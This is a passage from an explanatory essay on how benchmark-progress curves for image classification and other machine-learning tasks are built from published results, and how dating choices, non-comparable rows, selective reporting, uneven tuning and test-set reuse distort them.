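EFF missed the paper unless it came out after July. The EFF curve for CIFAR-10 is flat for more than two years, and one extra row would end that stretch. Thoma's list isn't fully reliable either. For the CIFAR-100 result, he gives the year as 2016 but labels the paper as being from 2017.

Chess is the clearest case of several curves sharing one source. Grace, Constantin and EFF all drew on the Swedish association's ratings, so a flaw in that list would affect all three. If all three show steady progress in chess, they don't confirm it independently. EFF also merged data from Grace's survey and Constantin's essay, so comparing the EFF notebook with either one partly compares the same data with itself.

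The AI Index, a yearly report that Stanford University has published since 2017, also collects benchmark results. Several editions took them from Papers with Code, so a chart in those editions that matches a Papers with Code leaderboard does not independently confirm it. The curves that Ott and colleagues sorted by shape also use Papers with Code data.

Fully independent evidence would come from a contest's official results, or from someone who collected results from the papers without using the lists. LeCun's MNIST page comes close to this for the early years. Constantin's figures from it start in 1998, with error rates of 0.7–0.8%, while the EFF table starts in 2002.

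### The closure and the archive

Papers with Code shut down in July 2025. Codesota, a competing leaderboard service that presents itself as the successor, dates the shutdown to July 24–25 and attributes it to Meta. Codesota has a reason to stress how much disappeared, but its date fits with the July 28 announcement of a feature called Trending Papers in the *Changelog* (2025) of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The old Papers with Code address now leads to Trending Papers, though Papers with Code does not appear in the changelog.

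Trending Papers could not replace the leaderboards because it does not record benchmark results. It ranks papers by how many GitHub stars their code has recently received, which is a measure of attention.

The data from Papers with Code survived better than the website. The site had offered its whole database for download, and Ecosyste.ms' *Papers with code datasets* preserves the list of files, including one with all the evaluation tables. The download links pointed to the site's own servers, but staff at Hugging Face made a separate copy. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds about 576,000 papers with abstracts, 300,000 links between papers and code, 15,000 datasets, 8,730 methods and 2,250 rows of evaluation tables. Hugging Face dates the files to the end of July.

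The archive's 2,250 rows and Codesota's 9,327 leaderboards probably count different things. Papers with Code organized its scraped data by task, and each task can contain many datasets, each with its own table. If the archive keeps that structure, 2,250 rows could easily hold all the leaderboards. A researcher would need to unpack the nested tables before counting them.

The Papers with Code archive will get no new results, which is fine for a study of early benchmarks, since the results of 2005 or 2012 were already old when the site closed. Its weakness for this purpose is that the site was not running before 2018, so people reconstructed all of its earlier entries afterward.

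### AI agents as collectors

In May 2026 Niels Rogge, who works on open-source software at Hugging Face, launched a new site under the Papers with Code name. He uses AI agents to read papers and build the leaderboards, and at the launch he was checking the results himself. Rogge (2026) explains in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* that when a user submits a paper, AI adds the task, methods, code and evaluation results. A week after the launch the site had about 3,000 results. The post doesn't give an error rate for the extraction.

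The new site is not yet much use for history. Rogge started with models that Hugging Face's own software library supports, and with prominent papers he already knew were at the top of their field. That is a sensible way to rebuild a leaderboard for people choosing a model today, but it would be a poor sample for a study of progress because it leaves out the ordinary results that show how a family of methods was doing below the record. Rogge's later work on search covers many more papers. According to a summary of Rogge's *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search*, the site has a searchable index of over 110,000 papers, about a fifth of the number in the archive.

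A program of this kind might be able to recover the results from before 2012. To add one row, it has to find the right table in a paper, identify the table's dataset and metric, pick the score of the paper's own system, and attach a date. Today's language models can read old PDF files, so the format is a smaller obstacle than it was when the EFF team pasted Atari tables by hand. A paper's comparison table often repeats the scores of earlier systems, so a single paper from 2013 might supply several missing points from 2009 or 2010.

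Checking the output would be harder, because extraction programs are usually tested against rows that people have entered, and there are few of these for the early years. For results from before 2012, the EFF tables have two rows for CIFAR-10, none for CIFAR-100, and two for ImageNet. MNIST, with 20, is the only one of the four with enough early rows for a meaningful test, and most of those have a made-up day and month. A program that did well on papers from 2020 might do worse on older ones, written before authors had settled on standard names and test conditions, and nobody would notice this from the surviving tables.

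No extraction program can recover information that nobody printed. Benenson started his list because papers left out their strongest rivals, and data extracted from those papers will have the same omissions. A program can collect far more rows than he did, but someone still has to open the paper and check that the number means what the table suggests, as he did for every entry.

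## How is a curve built from a list of published results?

Turning a tracker's list into a state-of-the-art curve takes five steps: fix the metric, date each row, remove rows that are not comparable, take the running best, and record the gaps. Most of these steps involve a choice that can change the curve's shape. Benenson's CIFAR-10 table is a good example because only ten of its 49 rows date from 2011 or 2012, when the record fell fast. The table is on *Classification datasets results*, the image classification page of his tracker. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten categories such as bird and truck.

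The ten early rows are below, each with the date Eckersley and Nasser gave it in the EFF notebook. We calculated the percentage falls in this section from the listed scores, except where we name a paper as the source.

| System | Accuracy | Error | Year in Benenson's table | Day in the EFF notebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer network | 79.6% | 20.4% | 2011 | July 1, 2011 |
| Kernel descriptors | 80% | 20% | 2011 | July 1, 2011 |
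| "Manually classifying" | 94% | 6% | 2011 | no row |
| Recursive representations | 79.7% | 20.3% | 2012 | December 3, 2012 |
| Local transformations | 82.2% | 17.8% | 2012 | June 26, 2012 |
| Sum-product networks | 83.96% | 16.04% | 2012 | December 3, 2012 |
| Dropout network | 84.4% | 15.6% | 2012 | July 3, 2012 |
| Average of eight networks | 88.79% | 11.21% | 2012 | June 16, 2012 |
| Network from the AlexNet paper | 89% | 11% | 2012 | December 3, 2012 |
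| Automatically tuned network | 90.5% | 9.5% | 2012 | December 3, 2012 |

### Fix the metric

Benenson lists accuracy for CIFAR-10 and error for MNIST, so the first step is to convert every result to an error rate. Any rounding in the published figures remains after conversion. The CIFAR-10 result listed as 89% could be anything from 88.5% to 89.5%, so it may not have beaten the one listed as 88.79%.

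Two results can both be percentages but measure different kinds of error. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) reports a 47.2% error for the winner of the 2010 ImageNet contest, while the EFF notebook lists 28.2% for the same system. Both are right, because the first figure counts only the system's top guess and the second is top-5 error. Combining the paper's 2010 figure with the notebook's 2011 figure (25.8%) would show a 45% fall in one year, when top-5 error fell 9%.

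The metric also includes who takes the test and on which images, so the 94% row doesn't belong on the curve. It comes from *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), a blog post by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who sorted 400 of the images himself and got about 94% right. The row looks like any other in the table, but including it would keep the curve flat at 6% error from 2011 until a network reached 4.41% in February 2015, hiding the period in which machines' error fell from 20% to about 6%.

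Benenson's table for SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from Google Street View photographs, also includes a human error estimate of 2%, dated 2011. The machine results start at 4.9% in 2012 and reach 1.94% in June 2013, a fall of 60% in about a year. If the human row is included, the curve falls only from 2% to 1.94% over the same period. The EFF notebook has neither human row, so the two trackers give different curves for the same benchmarks.

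MNIST has a different kind of stray row, an error of 14.53% from a 2015 paper. The next worst result in the table is 1.5%, so the row is probably a copying mistake or a result on a different test. It doesn't affect a state-of-the-art curve, though it would distort an average or a chart of all the results. But if someone had typed 0.1453% instead, the row would have beaten the real record of 0.21% and remained the lowest point on the curve. The rows that set records therefore need the most careful checking.

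### Date each row

Take four of the machine results, with errors of 20% in 2011 and 17.8%, 15.6% and 11.21% in 2012. Someone who knows only the years, and who lines up the 2012 results from worst to best, gets a curve that falls by 11%, then 12%, then 28%. That looks like steady progress that is starting to speed up. (The 16.04% row would split the middle step into 10% and 3%.)

The dates in the EFF notebook put the same results in a different order. The 11.21% error comes first, on June 16, when the CVPR computer vision conference opened. The 17.8% follows on June 26 and the 15.6% on July 3, so neither sets a record, and the curve drops 44% in a single step, from 20% to 11.21%. The three 2012 results span only 17 days.

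If only the year of each result is known, a cautious option is to plot one point per year. The best error is then 20% in 2011 and 9.5% in 2012, a fall of 53%. This avoids guessing the order of results within a year.

A third option is to use the date a paper first appeared as a preprint, a version that researchers put online themselves, often before a conference accepts it. The 11.21% result comes from Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, a technical report dated February 2012. The 17.8% result comes from Sohn and Lee (2012), *Learning Invariant Representations with Local Transformations*, whose preprint appeared in June, the month of their conference. Hinton and colleagues posted their preprint in July. With these dates, the curve still has a single step of 44%, but it comes four months earlier.

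Preprint dates can also mislead, because researchers revise preprints. The 9.5% row cites *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012), which describes a program that chooses a network's settings automatically. The preprint went online in June 2012, but a version from August still reports an error of 14.98%. The better score must have come later, probably with the conference paper in December. Dating the row by the preprint would put the 9.5% error six months too early and remove December's 11% result from the curve. The relevant date is when the score became public, which can be later than the date of the paper.

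Using one kind of date throughout also matters. Preprints were less common in the early years of these benchmarks, so a tracker will often have conference dates for old results and preprint dates for newer ones. Sohn and Lee list a result of 82.0% (an error of 18%) from NIPS in December 2011. If that result keeps its conference date and the 11.21% result gets its preprint date, they are two months apart, compared with six months if both have conference dates. Mixing the two makes progress look three times as fast at the point where the kind of date changes.

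The best date to use depends on the question. Preprint dates better show what researchers could have known at the time, while conference dates are more uniform and easier to find for old papers. A sensible approach is to record both and check whether the curve has the same shape with each. Here the single step appears with both, and the gradual version came only from sorting the results by score.

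### Remove rows that are not comparable

Two systems can be evaluated on the same test set after very different training, and for CIFAR-10 only the papers give the details. Five differences in training matter most.

Researchers often enlarge a training set by adding altered copies of its images, for example shifted a few pixels or mirrored. Cireşan and colleagues found that randomly shifted copies cut a network's error from 28% to 20%, and that scaling, rotation and larger shifts cut it by about another three points. Other papers report errors both without and with altered copies. *Maxout Networks* (2013) gives 11.68% without them and 9.35% with them, and *Network In Network* (2013) gives 10.41% and 8.81%. Benenson took the lower error in both cases, which is reasonable for a list of the best results. Hinton and colleagues used no altered copies, so the table compares their 15.6% with results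 obtained with them.

The shape of the curve depends on whether it includes averages of several networks. Cireşan and colleagues reached 11.21% error by averaging the predictions of eight networks. Individually, the eight had a mean error of 17.42%, and the best got 15.63%. Five months later, Hinton and colleagues reported almost the same error, 15.6%, for one network without added images. A curve that admits only single networks would therefore fall by 22% in 2012, from 20% to 15.63%, instead of by 44%. DropConnect, the record holder of June 2013, averaged 12 networks to reach 9.32%, which was 0.03 points better than the maxout network.

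A system can classify several shifted or mirrored versions of a test image and combine its guesses. According to *Hyper-parameter optimization of Deep Convolutional Networks for object recognition* (2015), leading CIFAR-10 scores usually relied on this method and on added training images. A score based on a single view of each image is at a disadvantage in comparison.

Developers usually hold back part of the training set, called the validation set, to compare different settings of their system. On CIFAR-10 this is often 10,000 of the 50,000 training images. Some papers report the error on those images instead of the test error. Snoek and colleagues, for example, plot validation error and give the test error only in the text. Others put the validation images back for a final round of training, which gives the system 25% more images to learn from. The maxout network had an error of 13.2% without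 them and 11.68% with them. *Hyperband* (2016), which presents another method for choosing settings, attributes rival systems' better scores to the extra images and longer training.

Benenson separates his PASCAL VOC results by training data, but he lists all his CIFAR-10 results in one table. One 2015 row, with an accuracy of 93.34%, comes from a paper with "Regularization using Unlabeled Data" in its title. Nothing else in the table suggests that the system may have trained on extra data. The result didn't set a record, so it doesn't affect the curve.

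Some cases are hard to classify under any rule. Sohn and Lee did not add images, but their system compares each patch of a picture with shifted, rotated and scaled versions of its filters, which probably has some of the same effect. Hinton and colleagues had to make similar distinctions on MNIST. They counted altered training images, knowledge about shapes built into a convolutional network, and preliminary training without labels as "tricks". The best published result they gave for a standard network without any of these was 160 mistakes on 10,000 digits, and their own method reduced this to about 110. Cireşan and colleagues had already reached 23 mistakes in February, using 35 networks and distorted digits. Both results were MNIST records in 2012, but for different classes of system.

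### Take the running best

Once the metric, dates and comparison rule are settled, building the curve means sorting the results by date and keeping the best score so far. The next table does this twice for CIFAR-10, once for any machine result and once for systems trained without added images. The 2011 system is assumed to have had none. Dates are those on which a score was public, as far as the papers show. For the maxout network and *Network In Network*, they are the months in which the papers first appeared, and the scores may have changed in later versions.

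| Date | New result | Best error, any system | Best error, no added images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Kernel descriptors | 20% | 20% |
| February 2012 | Cireşan and colleagues | 11.21% | 20% |
| June 2012 | Sohn and Lee | 11.21% | 17.8% |
| July 2012 | Hinton and colleagues | 11.21% | 15.6% |
| August 2012 | Snoek and colleagues | 11.21% | 14.98% |
| December 2012 | Snoek and colleagues, with added images | 9.5% | 14.98% |
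| February 2013 | *Maxout Networks* | 9.35% | 11.68% |
| June 2013 | DropConnect | 9.32% | 11.68% |
| December 2013 | *Network In Network* | 8.81% | 10.41% |

The first curve drops by 44% in one step, then by 15%, and then barely moves for a year. The second falls by 11%, 12%, 4%, 22% and 11%, without a sharp drop or a plateau. Their total falls over the whole period are fairly close, at 56% and 48%. Someone could use the first curve to argue that image recognition jumped in early 2012, or the second to argue that it improved by regular steps, and the numbers would be correct in either case.

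The second curve suits someone studying methods better because it removes one kind of help that has little to do with the network's design. But it still mixes systems that trained on the validation images with systems that did not, and one of its points is doubtful. *Hyperband* reports in a footnote that its researchers could not reproduce the 14.98% error, even after Snoek and colleagues sent them the settings. Without that point, a result of 15.13% from January 2013 joins the curve, and the step to the maxout network grows from 22% to 23%.

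Comparison tables in later papers can help check a list like this. *Towards Dropout Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) includes a table that excludes systems trained on added images. It matches the second curve on 15.6%, 11.68% and 10.41%, but omits the 14.98% result.

### Record the gaps

Benenson's CIFAR-10 rows start in 2011, although the dataset dates from 2009. Researchers were publishing results on it by 2010, but the table omits at least four early ones. Sohn and Lee list three of them, an accuracy of 78.9% from 2010 and accuracies of 80.5% and 82.0% from 2011. The 80.5% comes from *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, February 1, 2011). Cireşan and colleagues' 2012 report lists the fourth, an error of 18.5% from 2011.

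With these results added, the error falls from 21.1% to 19.5%, 18.5% and then 18.0% before 2012, which are relative reductions of 8%, 5% and 3%. The 20% result is no longer a record. The large reduction of February 2012 shrinks from 44% to 38%. Cireşan and colleagues report 39% because they measured from 18.5%. That reduction stands out more than before, though, because it now follows two years of small gains. In the curve without added images, Sohn and Lee's result becomes a gain of only 1%.

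One early score is hard to date. Snoek and colleagues say that a human expert had tuned a convolutional network to an error of 18% on CIFAR-10, and they cite the 2009 report that introduced the dataset as the source. The expert's settings came with publicly available code, in a file whose name includes "18pct". If the score dates from 2009, the record without added images did not improve until June 2012. If it dates from 2011, it only ties that year's record. A reconstruction should leave the score out of the main curve and mention it in a note.

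Benenson's MNIST table has similar gaps. It omits the years before 2002 and goes straight from a record error of 0.35% in 2010 to 0.23% in 2012, a fall of 34%. But Cireşan and colleagues report that they had reached 0.27% in 2011 by averaging several networks. Adding that result splits the fall into steps of 23% and 15%.

Missing results don't always distort the curve in the same way. On MNIST, adding the missing result split one large step into two ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, adding the missing results made the step smaller and made progress in the years before it look slower.

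### A checklist

Someone else should be able to rebuild the curve from the notes that go with it. For that, a reconstruction needs to do the following:

1. Save the source table as downloaded, with the date, and make changes only in a copy.
2. State the test set, the unit and the number of guesses allowed, and remove human scores.
3. Give each row two dates, one for when the score became public and one for the conference, and mark any that are guesses.
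4. Open the paper behind every record, and note any added images, outside data, averaging, multiple test views and use of validation images.
5. Write down the rule for which rows count before drawing the curve, and keep a list of the excluded rows with reasons.
6. Search the comparison tables of the papers for missing results, especially from the benchmark's first years, and mark the years that remain empty.
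7. Draw the curve under at least two dating rules and two comparison rules, and report the size of the largest step under each.

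## How does selective reporting bend a curve?

A curve built by that checklist still contains only the results that researchers chose to make public. Selective reporting is the tendency to record good results and leave out poor, tied or rival ones. Some of its effects make steady progress look like a sudden jump, while others make a field that is barely moving appear to improve smoothly.

### Failures and ties

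Researchers who fail to beat a record often don't publish the attempt. The missing attempts don't change the state-of-the-art curve, but they make a flat stretch harder to interpret, because a reader can't tell whether twenty groups tried and failed or nobody tried. The next big step probably came from a new idea if twenty groups had failed before it, but it may only reflect renewed interest if nobody had tried.

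A tiny gain over the record is easier to publish than a tie, so published results tend to include many small gains. This makes progress look smoother than it did to the people running the experiments.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) collects several measurements of how rarely negative results appear. In psychology, 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 papers that journals had promised to publish whatever the outcome. Researchers may save their riskier ideas for the second kind of paper, so bias may not explain the whole gap. In machine learning, McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles on solving the equations of fluid flow and found that 93% claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, and that 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

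### The missing rival

Benenson started *Who is the best at X?* because so many papers left out the best-performing methods. Suppose the record error is 18%, and a new paper reports 14% but compares itself only with a system at 22%. A curve built from that paper's comparison table will show a 36% cut in error, when the real cut is 22%. The curve will be correct if the person drawing it finds the 18% result in another paper.

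The best-known audit of this problem, *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009), collected a decade of published document-search scores on test collections from TREC, a series of search contests that NIST organises. Researchers had reported gains in dozens of experiments and claimed statistical significance for many of them, but the scores showed little sign of improvement over the decade. The researchers had often compared their new methods with ones that scored below the median system in the original contests.

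In a companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues went through every paper at the SIGIR conference from 1998 to 2008 and the CIKM conference from 2004 to 2008, and found 108 with relevant scores. Only three reported a score above the best automatic system's in the corresponding contest. On one collection, Terrier, a free search program, beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

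Five papers that each report a 10% gain seem to compound to 61%, even if all five started from the same weak system. Someone who trusted the individual claims would therefore imagine a steep, smooth rise, but the running best of the actual scores is almost flat. A state-of-the-art curve plots that running best, so it gives some protection against weak comparison methods. This only works if everyone reports on the same test, though, and the 108 papers used 83 different test collections.

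A curve can also mislead if it covers only one family of methods. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to reproduce 18 neural recommenders (programs that suggest items such as films or articles) from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, and succeeded with only seven. Tuned simple methods often beat six of the seven. The other one beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

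One of their tests used data on which research articles people had saved. For each user, the score is the share of held-back articles that appear among the program's first 50 suggestions. A neural recommender from 2015 scored 5.4%, and one from 2017 scored 7.7%, a gain of over 40% in two years, so a curve of neural methods alone would show clear progress. But a tuned version of a much simpler method, which suggests articles similar to those a user has already saved, scored 18.4%, so the neural methods were improving well below the best score.

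Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call this "phantom progress". They blame poor tuning and the choice of comparison methods, since researchers often compare a new neural method only with older neural ones. Their test slightly favoured the simple methods, because they tuned those themselves but ran the neural methods with the settings from the original papers. Their extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural approaches.

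*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that similar problems persist in research on programs that learn from networks of linked items. In 67.1% of the papers it analysed, at least one method scored significantly lower than it had in an earlier paper. The problem was less common on a group of benchmarks with a hand-maintained leaderboard, where authors could easily look up the best scores.

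### Tuning one side only

Authors can include the right comparison method and still test it unfairly. A neural network has many settings, such as its learning rate, that developers choose by trial and error. They usually spend months on their own system and much less time on the comparison method.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested how much this matters for programs that predict the next word of a text. Two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and NAS, which an automated search had found, had recently overtaken the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997. Melis and colleagues gave all three the same automatic tuning and similar numbers of adjustable weights. The table shows their perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a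 program is still choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| Design | Published result | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

When Melis and colleagues tuned the designs equally, the oldest, the LSTM, came first, although the published results suggest steady progress through new designs. The LSTM's perplexity fell by 16%, compared with 5% for the highway network. Melis and colleagues think the highway network most likely improved less because its developers had already tuned it more thoroughly, though they can't rule out that their own set-up favoured the LSTM. On a third dataset, the three designs performed almost equally and slightly worse than the published best, probably because they were trained for only about a tenth as long.

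Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found a more extreme case in metric learning, which trains a system to place pictures of the same thing close together so that a program can search for similar images. Many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a classic method from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues retrained 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 with the same network and careful tuning, and ran each one ten times. Plotted by year of publication, the methods' accuracy was almost flat.

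On photographs of birds, the 2006 method's first result was a match 68.1% of the time, the highest score of all 14 methods. On cars it scored 81.8%, against 85.5% for the best newer method, and on products 73.1%, against 76.2%.

They traced the false slope to several practices:

- Some of the low scores for the older methods seem to come from a 2016 paper that used only a small part of the available training information. Later authors copied the numbers instead of rerunning the methods.
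- One widely cited paper from 2017 used a stronger starting network than its rivals. Before any metric learning, that network already scored 48.7% on the birds, and the rivals' network scored 41.1%.
- Most authors checked the test score repeatedly during training and reported the best one.

A state-of-the-art curve does not correct for uneven tuning, because the published scores really did rise. Part of the rise came from stronger networks and more favourable training, but on the curve it looks like the result of new methods. Uneven tuning exaggerates the gap between two methods at a given date, which looks like a jump. It also produces a smooth climb over several years if each paper favours its own system a little more than the previous paper did.

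The problem is not universal. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) had language models build simple baselines for 36 published deep learning results. The baselines matched or beat the original on 12, and the original kept its lead on the other 24. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026) examined claims that machine learning speeds up the design of physical structures and found that 8 of 28 compared solutions of unequal quality, a much lower share than McGreivy and Hakim found for fluid flow.

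### Benchmarks that become known late

Many benchmarks become popular only after someone has made progress on them. If every system does badly on a task for years, few people write about it and nobody adds it to a tracker. Once a method starts to work, papers appear, and the curve begins at that point. This is one reason to prefer, as Grace does, problems chosen early.

Selective reporting makes a single curve look smoother, but it makes jumps look more common than they are across a collection of curves. The single curve loses its early flat years, and a jump at the start can't be detected because there is no earlier trend to compare it with. The collection contains too many tasks on which progress suddenly took off. The size of either effect is unknown, because the audits of published results start with benchmarks that researchers were already using.

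The choice of benchmark can change the apparent trend. Armstrong and colleagues found no trend in ordinary document search but continuing improvement on a 2003 task of finding the best web pages on a broad topic. Someone who knew only the web task would think that search had improved steadily. Authors can also choose which benchmarks to report, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out.

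### Many attempts on one test set

Selective reporting can create apparent progress even when everyone is honest and tunes fairly. Suppose a system would misclassify 0.40% of an unlimited supply of handwritten digits. On a test set of 10,000 images it will make about 40 mistakes, but the exact number depends on which images are in the set. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For an error rate *p* on *n* images it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here gives √(0.004 × 0.996/10,000), or about 0.063 percentage points (roughly six images). Error rates of 0.39% and 0.40% differ by one image, so they can't show which system is better.

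Now suppose 10 teams each build a system with a true error of 0.40%, and the systems' mistakes are unrelated. The record goes to the luckiest team. With a bell-shaped spread of scores, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard errors better than the true value, and the best of 100 is 2.51 standard errors better. The expected records are therefore:

- best of 10: 0.40 − 1.54 × 0.063 ≈ 0.30%
- best of 100: 0.40 − 2.51 × 0.063 ≈ 0.24%

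(The bell curve is slightly off for such small counts, and an exact calculation gives 0.25% for the best of 100.)

If the 100 teams publish one after another, the record error rate falls from 0.40% to about 0.24% even though no system is better than any other. The fall slows because each further gain takes many more attempts. The resulting curve looks smooth, with diminishing returns, as it would for real progress on an easy benchmark. The MNIST records of 2012 and 2013, 0.23% and 0.21%, differ by only two test images.

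Developers can make this distortion worse by looking at earlier test scores when they design the next system. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the possible error then grows, in the worst case, with the square root of the number of attempts. Without such feedback, it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. For 100 attempts, the worst case with feedback is nearly five times as large as without it, if the constants in the two formulas are similar.

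### Why the effect is smaller in practice

The calculation assumed that the systems' mistakes were unrelated. In reality, most systems fail on the same badly written digits. If an unusually hard digit is in the test set, it hurts everyone, so it doesn't help any team to pull ahead by luck. When two systems' mistakes have a correlation of *r*, the lucky gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *r*). If any two systems share half of their mistakes, *r* is about 0.5. The expected records are then:

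| Attempts | No relation | Half of mistakes shared | Three quarters shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30% | 0.33% | 0.35% |
| 100 | 0.24% | 0.29% | 0.32% |

Mania and colleagues measured this overlap for 66 ImageNet systems. On average, two systems were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes were unrelated. That is a correlation of roughly 0.6, which would cut the lucky gain by more than a third. ImageNet also has more test images. Mania and colleagues calculated that researchers could test about 257,000 systems on 50,000 images and still, with 95% confidence, have every score within one point of the truth. When they allowed for the overlap, the number of systems rose about fourfold. Both figures hold only if nobody chose a system by looking at earlier scores.

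Testing on the same images also makes it easier to compare two systems. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) shows that only the images on which exactly one system fails matter for the comparison. If the first system fails on four images that the second gets right, and never the reverse, we can call the first worse with 95% confidence. A difference of one image is too small to support that conclusion.

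### Testing old systems on new images

The direct way to check for luck is to run the same systems on new images. Yadav and Bottou did this for MNIST. Its creators had prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the rest were lost. Yadav and Bottou worked out how the creators had processed the original scans, and rebuilt the missing 50,000. They then trained a range of systems on the usual training set and tested them on both groups of digits. Some of the results were:

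| System | Error on the official 10,000 | Error on the rebuilt 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| LeNet-5 (early convolutional network) | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 (modern network) | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 (modern network) | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Average of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every error rate was higher on the rebuilt digits, but the ranking was nearly the same. The error fell by about 70% from LeNet-5 to the best system on both sets, so a curve through these systems would have nearly the same shape on either. Only ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swapped places in the table, and they were just four images apart on the official set. Some of the increase in error may come from harder digits rather than overuse of the official set, because the error also rose for nearest neighbours, a simple method with little to tune.

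Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did the same for the other two benchmarks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They repeated the steps that had produced the original test sets, collecting 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3–15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11–14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet system lost six points of top-5 accuracy, which Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress.

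The newest systems lost the least accuracy on the new images. They should have lost the most if the old records had come from luck or from tuning to the test set, since their developers had the longest time to adapt to it. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the order of the systems barely changed. Recht and colleagues therefore think the new images were slightly harder. When they chose only the easiest new images, the ImageNet scores returned almost exactly to their original level.

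So reuse of the test set has probably not created the overall downward trend in image classification error. The order of two records that differ by only a few images is much less certain, so a curve's large steps are more reliable than its small ones. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) similarly reports that on Kaggle, a website that runs prediction contests, rankings on the public test data predicted rankings on data the organisers had kept hidden very well.

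### Private attempts on a live leaderboard

Some newer leaderboards have no fixed test set. On Chatbot Arena, users type a question, see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score. Each chatbot gets different questions and voters, so luck affects comparisons more than it does on MNIST and ImageNet, where models share the same test images. Even two copies of the same chatbot can get different scores.

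*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed this effect by entering two identical copies of one chatbot on a leaderboard. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other chatbots between them. Two different versions of a larger chatbot scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine others between them. A developer who could test two versions privately and publish only the better score would gain several places.

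Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately on a leaderboard and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Several of the researchers also work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

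Repeated private testing can split one improvement into a series of small records. In November 2024 the top place went from Google to OpenAI and back to Google within a week. Singh and colleagues think one company is unlikely to take the lead twice that quickly without testing several versions at once. They recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. Anyone drawing a curve could then count the attempts behind each record and estimate how much of the gain came from luck.

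## What can be read from a series with few points?

Hidden attempts matter most on a crowded leaderboard. Most early benchmarks have the simpler problem that few people published results on them, and those results are often months or years apart. These gaps can make steady progress look like a series of jumps, or hide a real jump.

### Steady progress seen at intervals

Suppose the lowest achievable error rate on a benchmark starts at 30% and falls every month by 2% of its current value. How this decline looks to a reader depends on how often results appear.

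| Results appear | Error rates | Fall from one result to the next |
|---|---|---|
| every month | 30.0%, 29.4%, 28.8% and so on | 2% each time |
| at yearly contests | 30.0%, 23.5%, 18.5%, 14.5% | 21.5% each time |
| at yearly contests, with the third cancelled | 30.0%, 23.5%, 14.5% | 21.5%, then 38% |

The error falls by 2% a month in all three rows, which compounds to 21.5% a year (0.98¹² ≈ 0.785). The first winner after the cancelled contest cuts the error by 38%, nearly twice as much as the previous winner, even though the rate of progress has not changed.

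Converting each fall to a yearly rate removes the illusion. After the two-year gap, the error is 0.616 of what it was. The square root of that is 0.785, so the yearly fall is again 21.5%. This conversion requires precise dates. If a tracker gives only years, a 2009 result and a 2010 result could be anywhere from a day to almost two years apart.

A long gap can also hide a jump. If one paper reports an error of 30% in 2005 and another reports 15% in 2010, a smooth line between them falls by about 13% a year and shows no jump. But the two results would be the same if the error had fallen by 2% a year to 27.7% in 2009, dropped to 15.3% with one new method, and then gone back to falling by 2% a year. That single step equals about 29 years of progress at the earlier rate.

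Even two records far apart in time limit how large a sudden improvement between them could have been. A record never gets worse, so no single step can be larger than the total fall in error. If the best systems enter every yearly contest and each winner cuts the error by about a fifth, no single step in those years halved it. The whole fifth may still have come from one paper, and the yearly CIFAR-10 points hid a large single step in this way. Such a series can therefore support Grace's phrase "on the scale of years" but no claim about shorter periods.

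When a series has few points before a big result, the earlier pace is uncertain. ImageNet had two yearly winners before AlexNet, which gives only one interval for judging that pace. In the AI Impacts study, Grace counted 48 events that were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but she did not call them robust, because the earlier trends were so unclear.

### Sorting a thousand curves by shape

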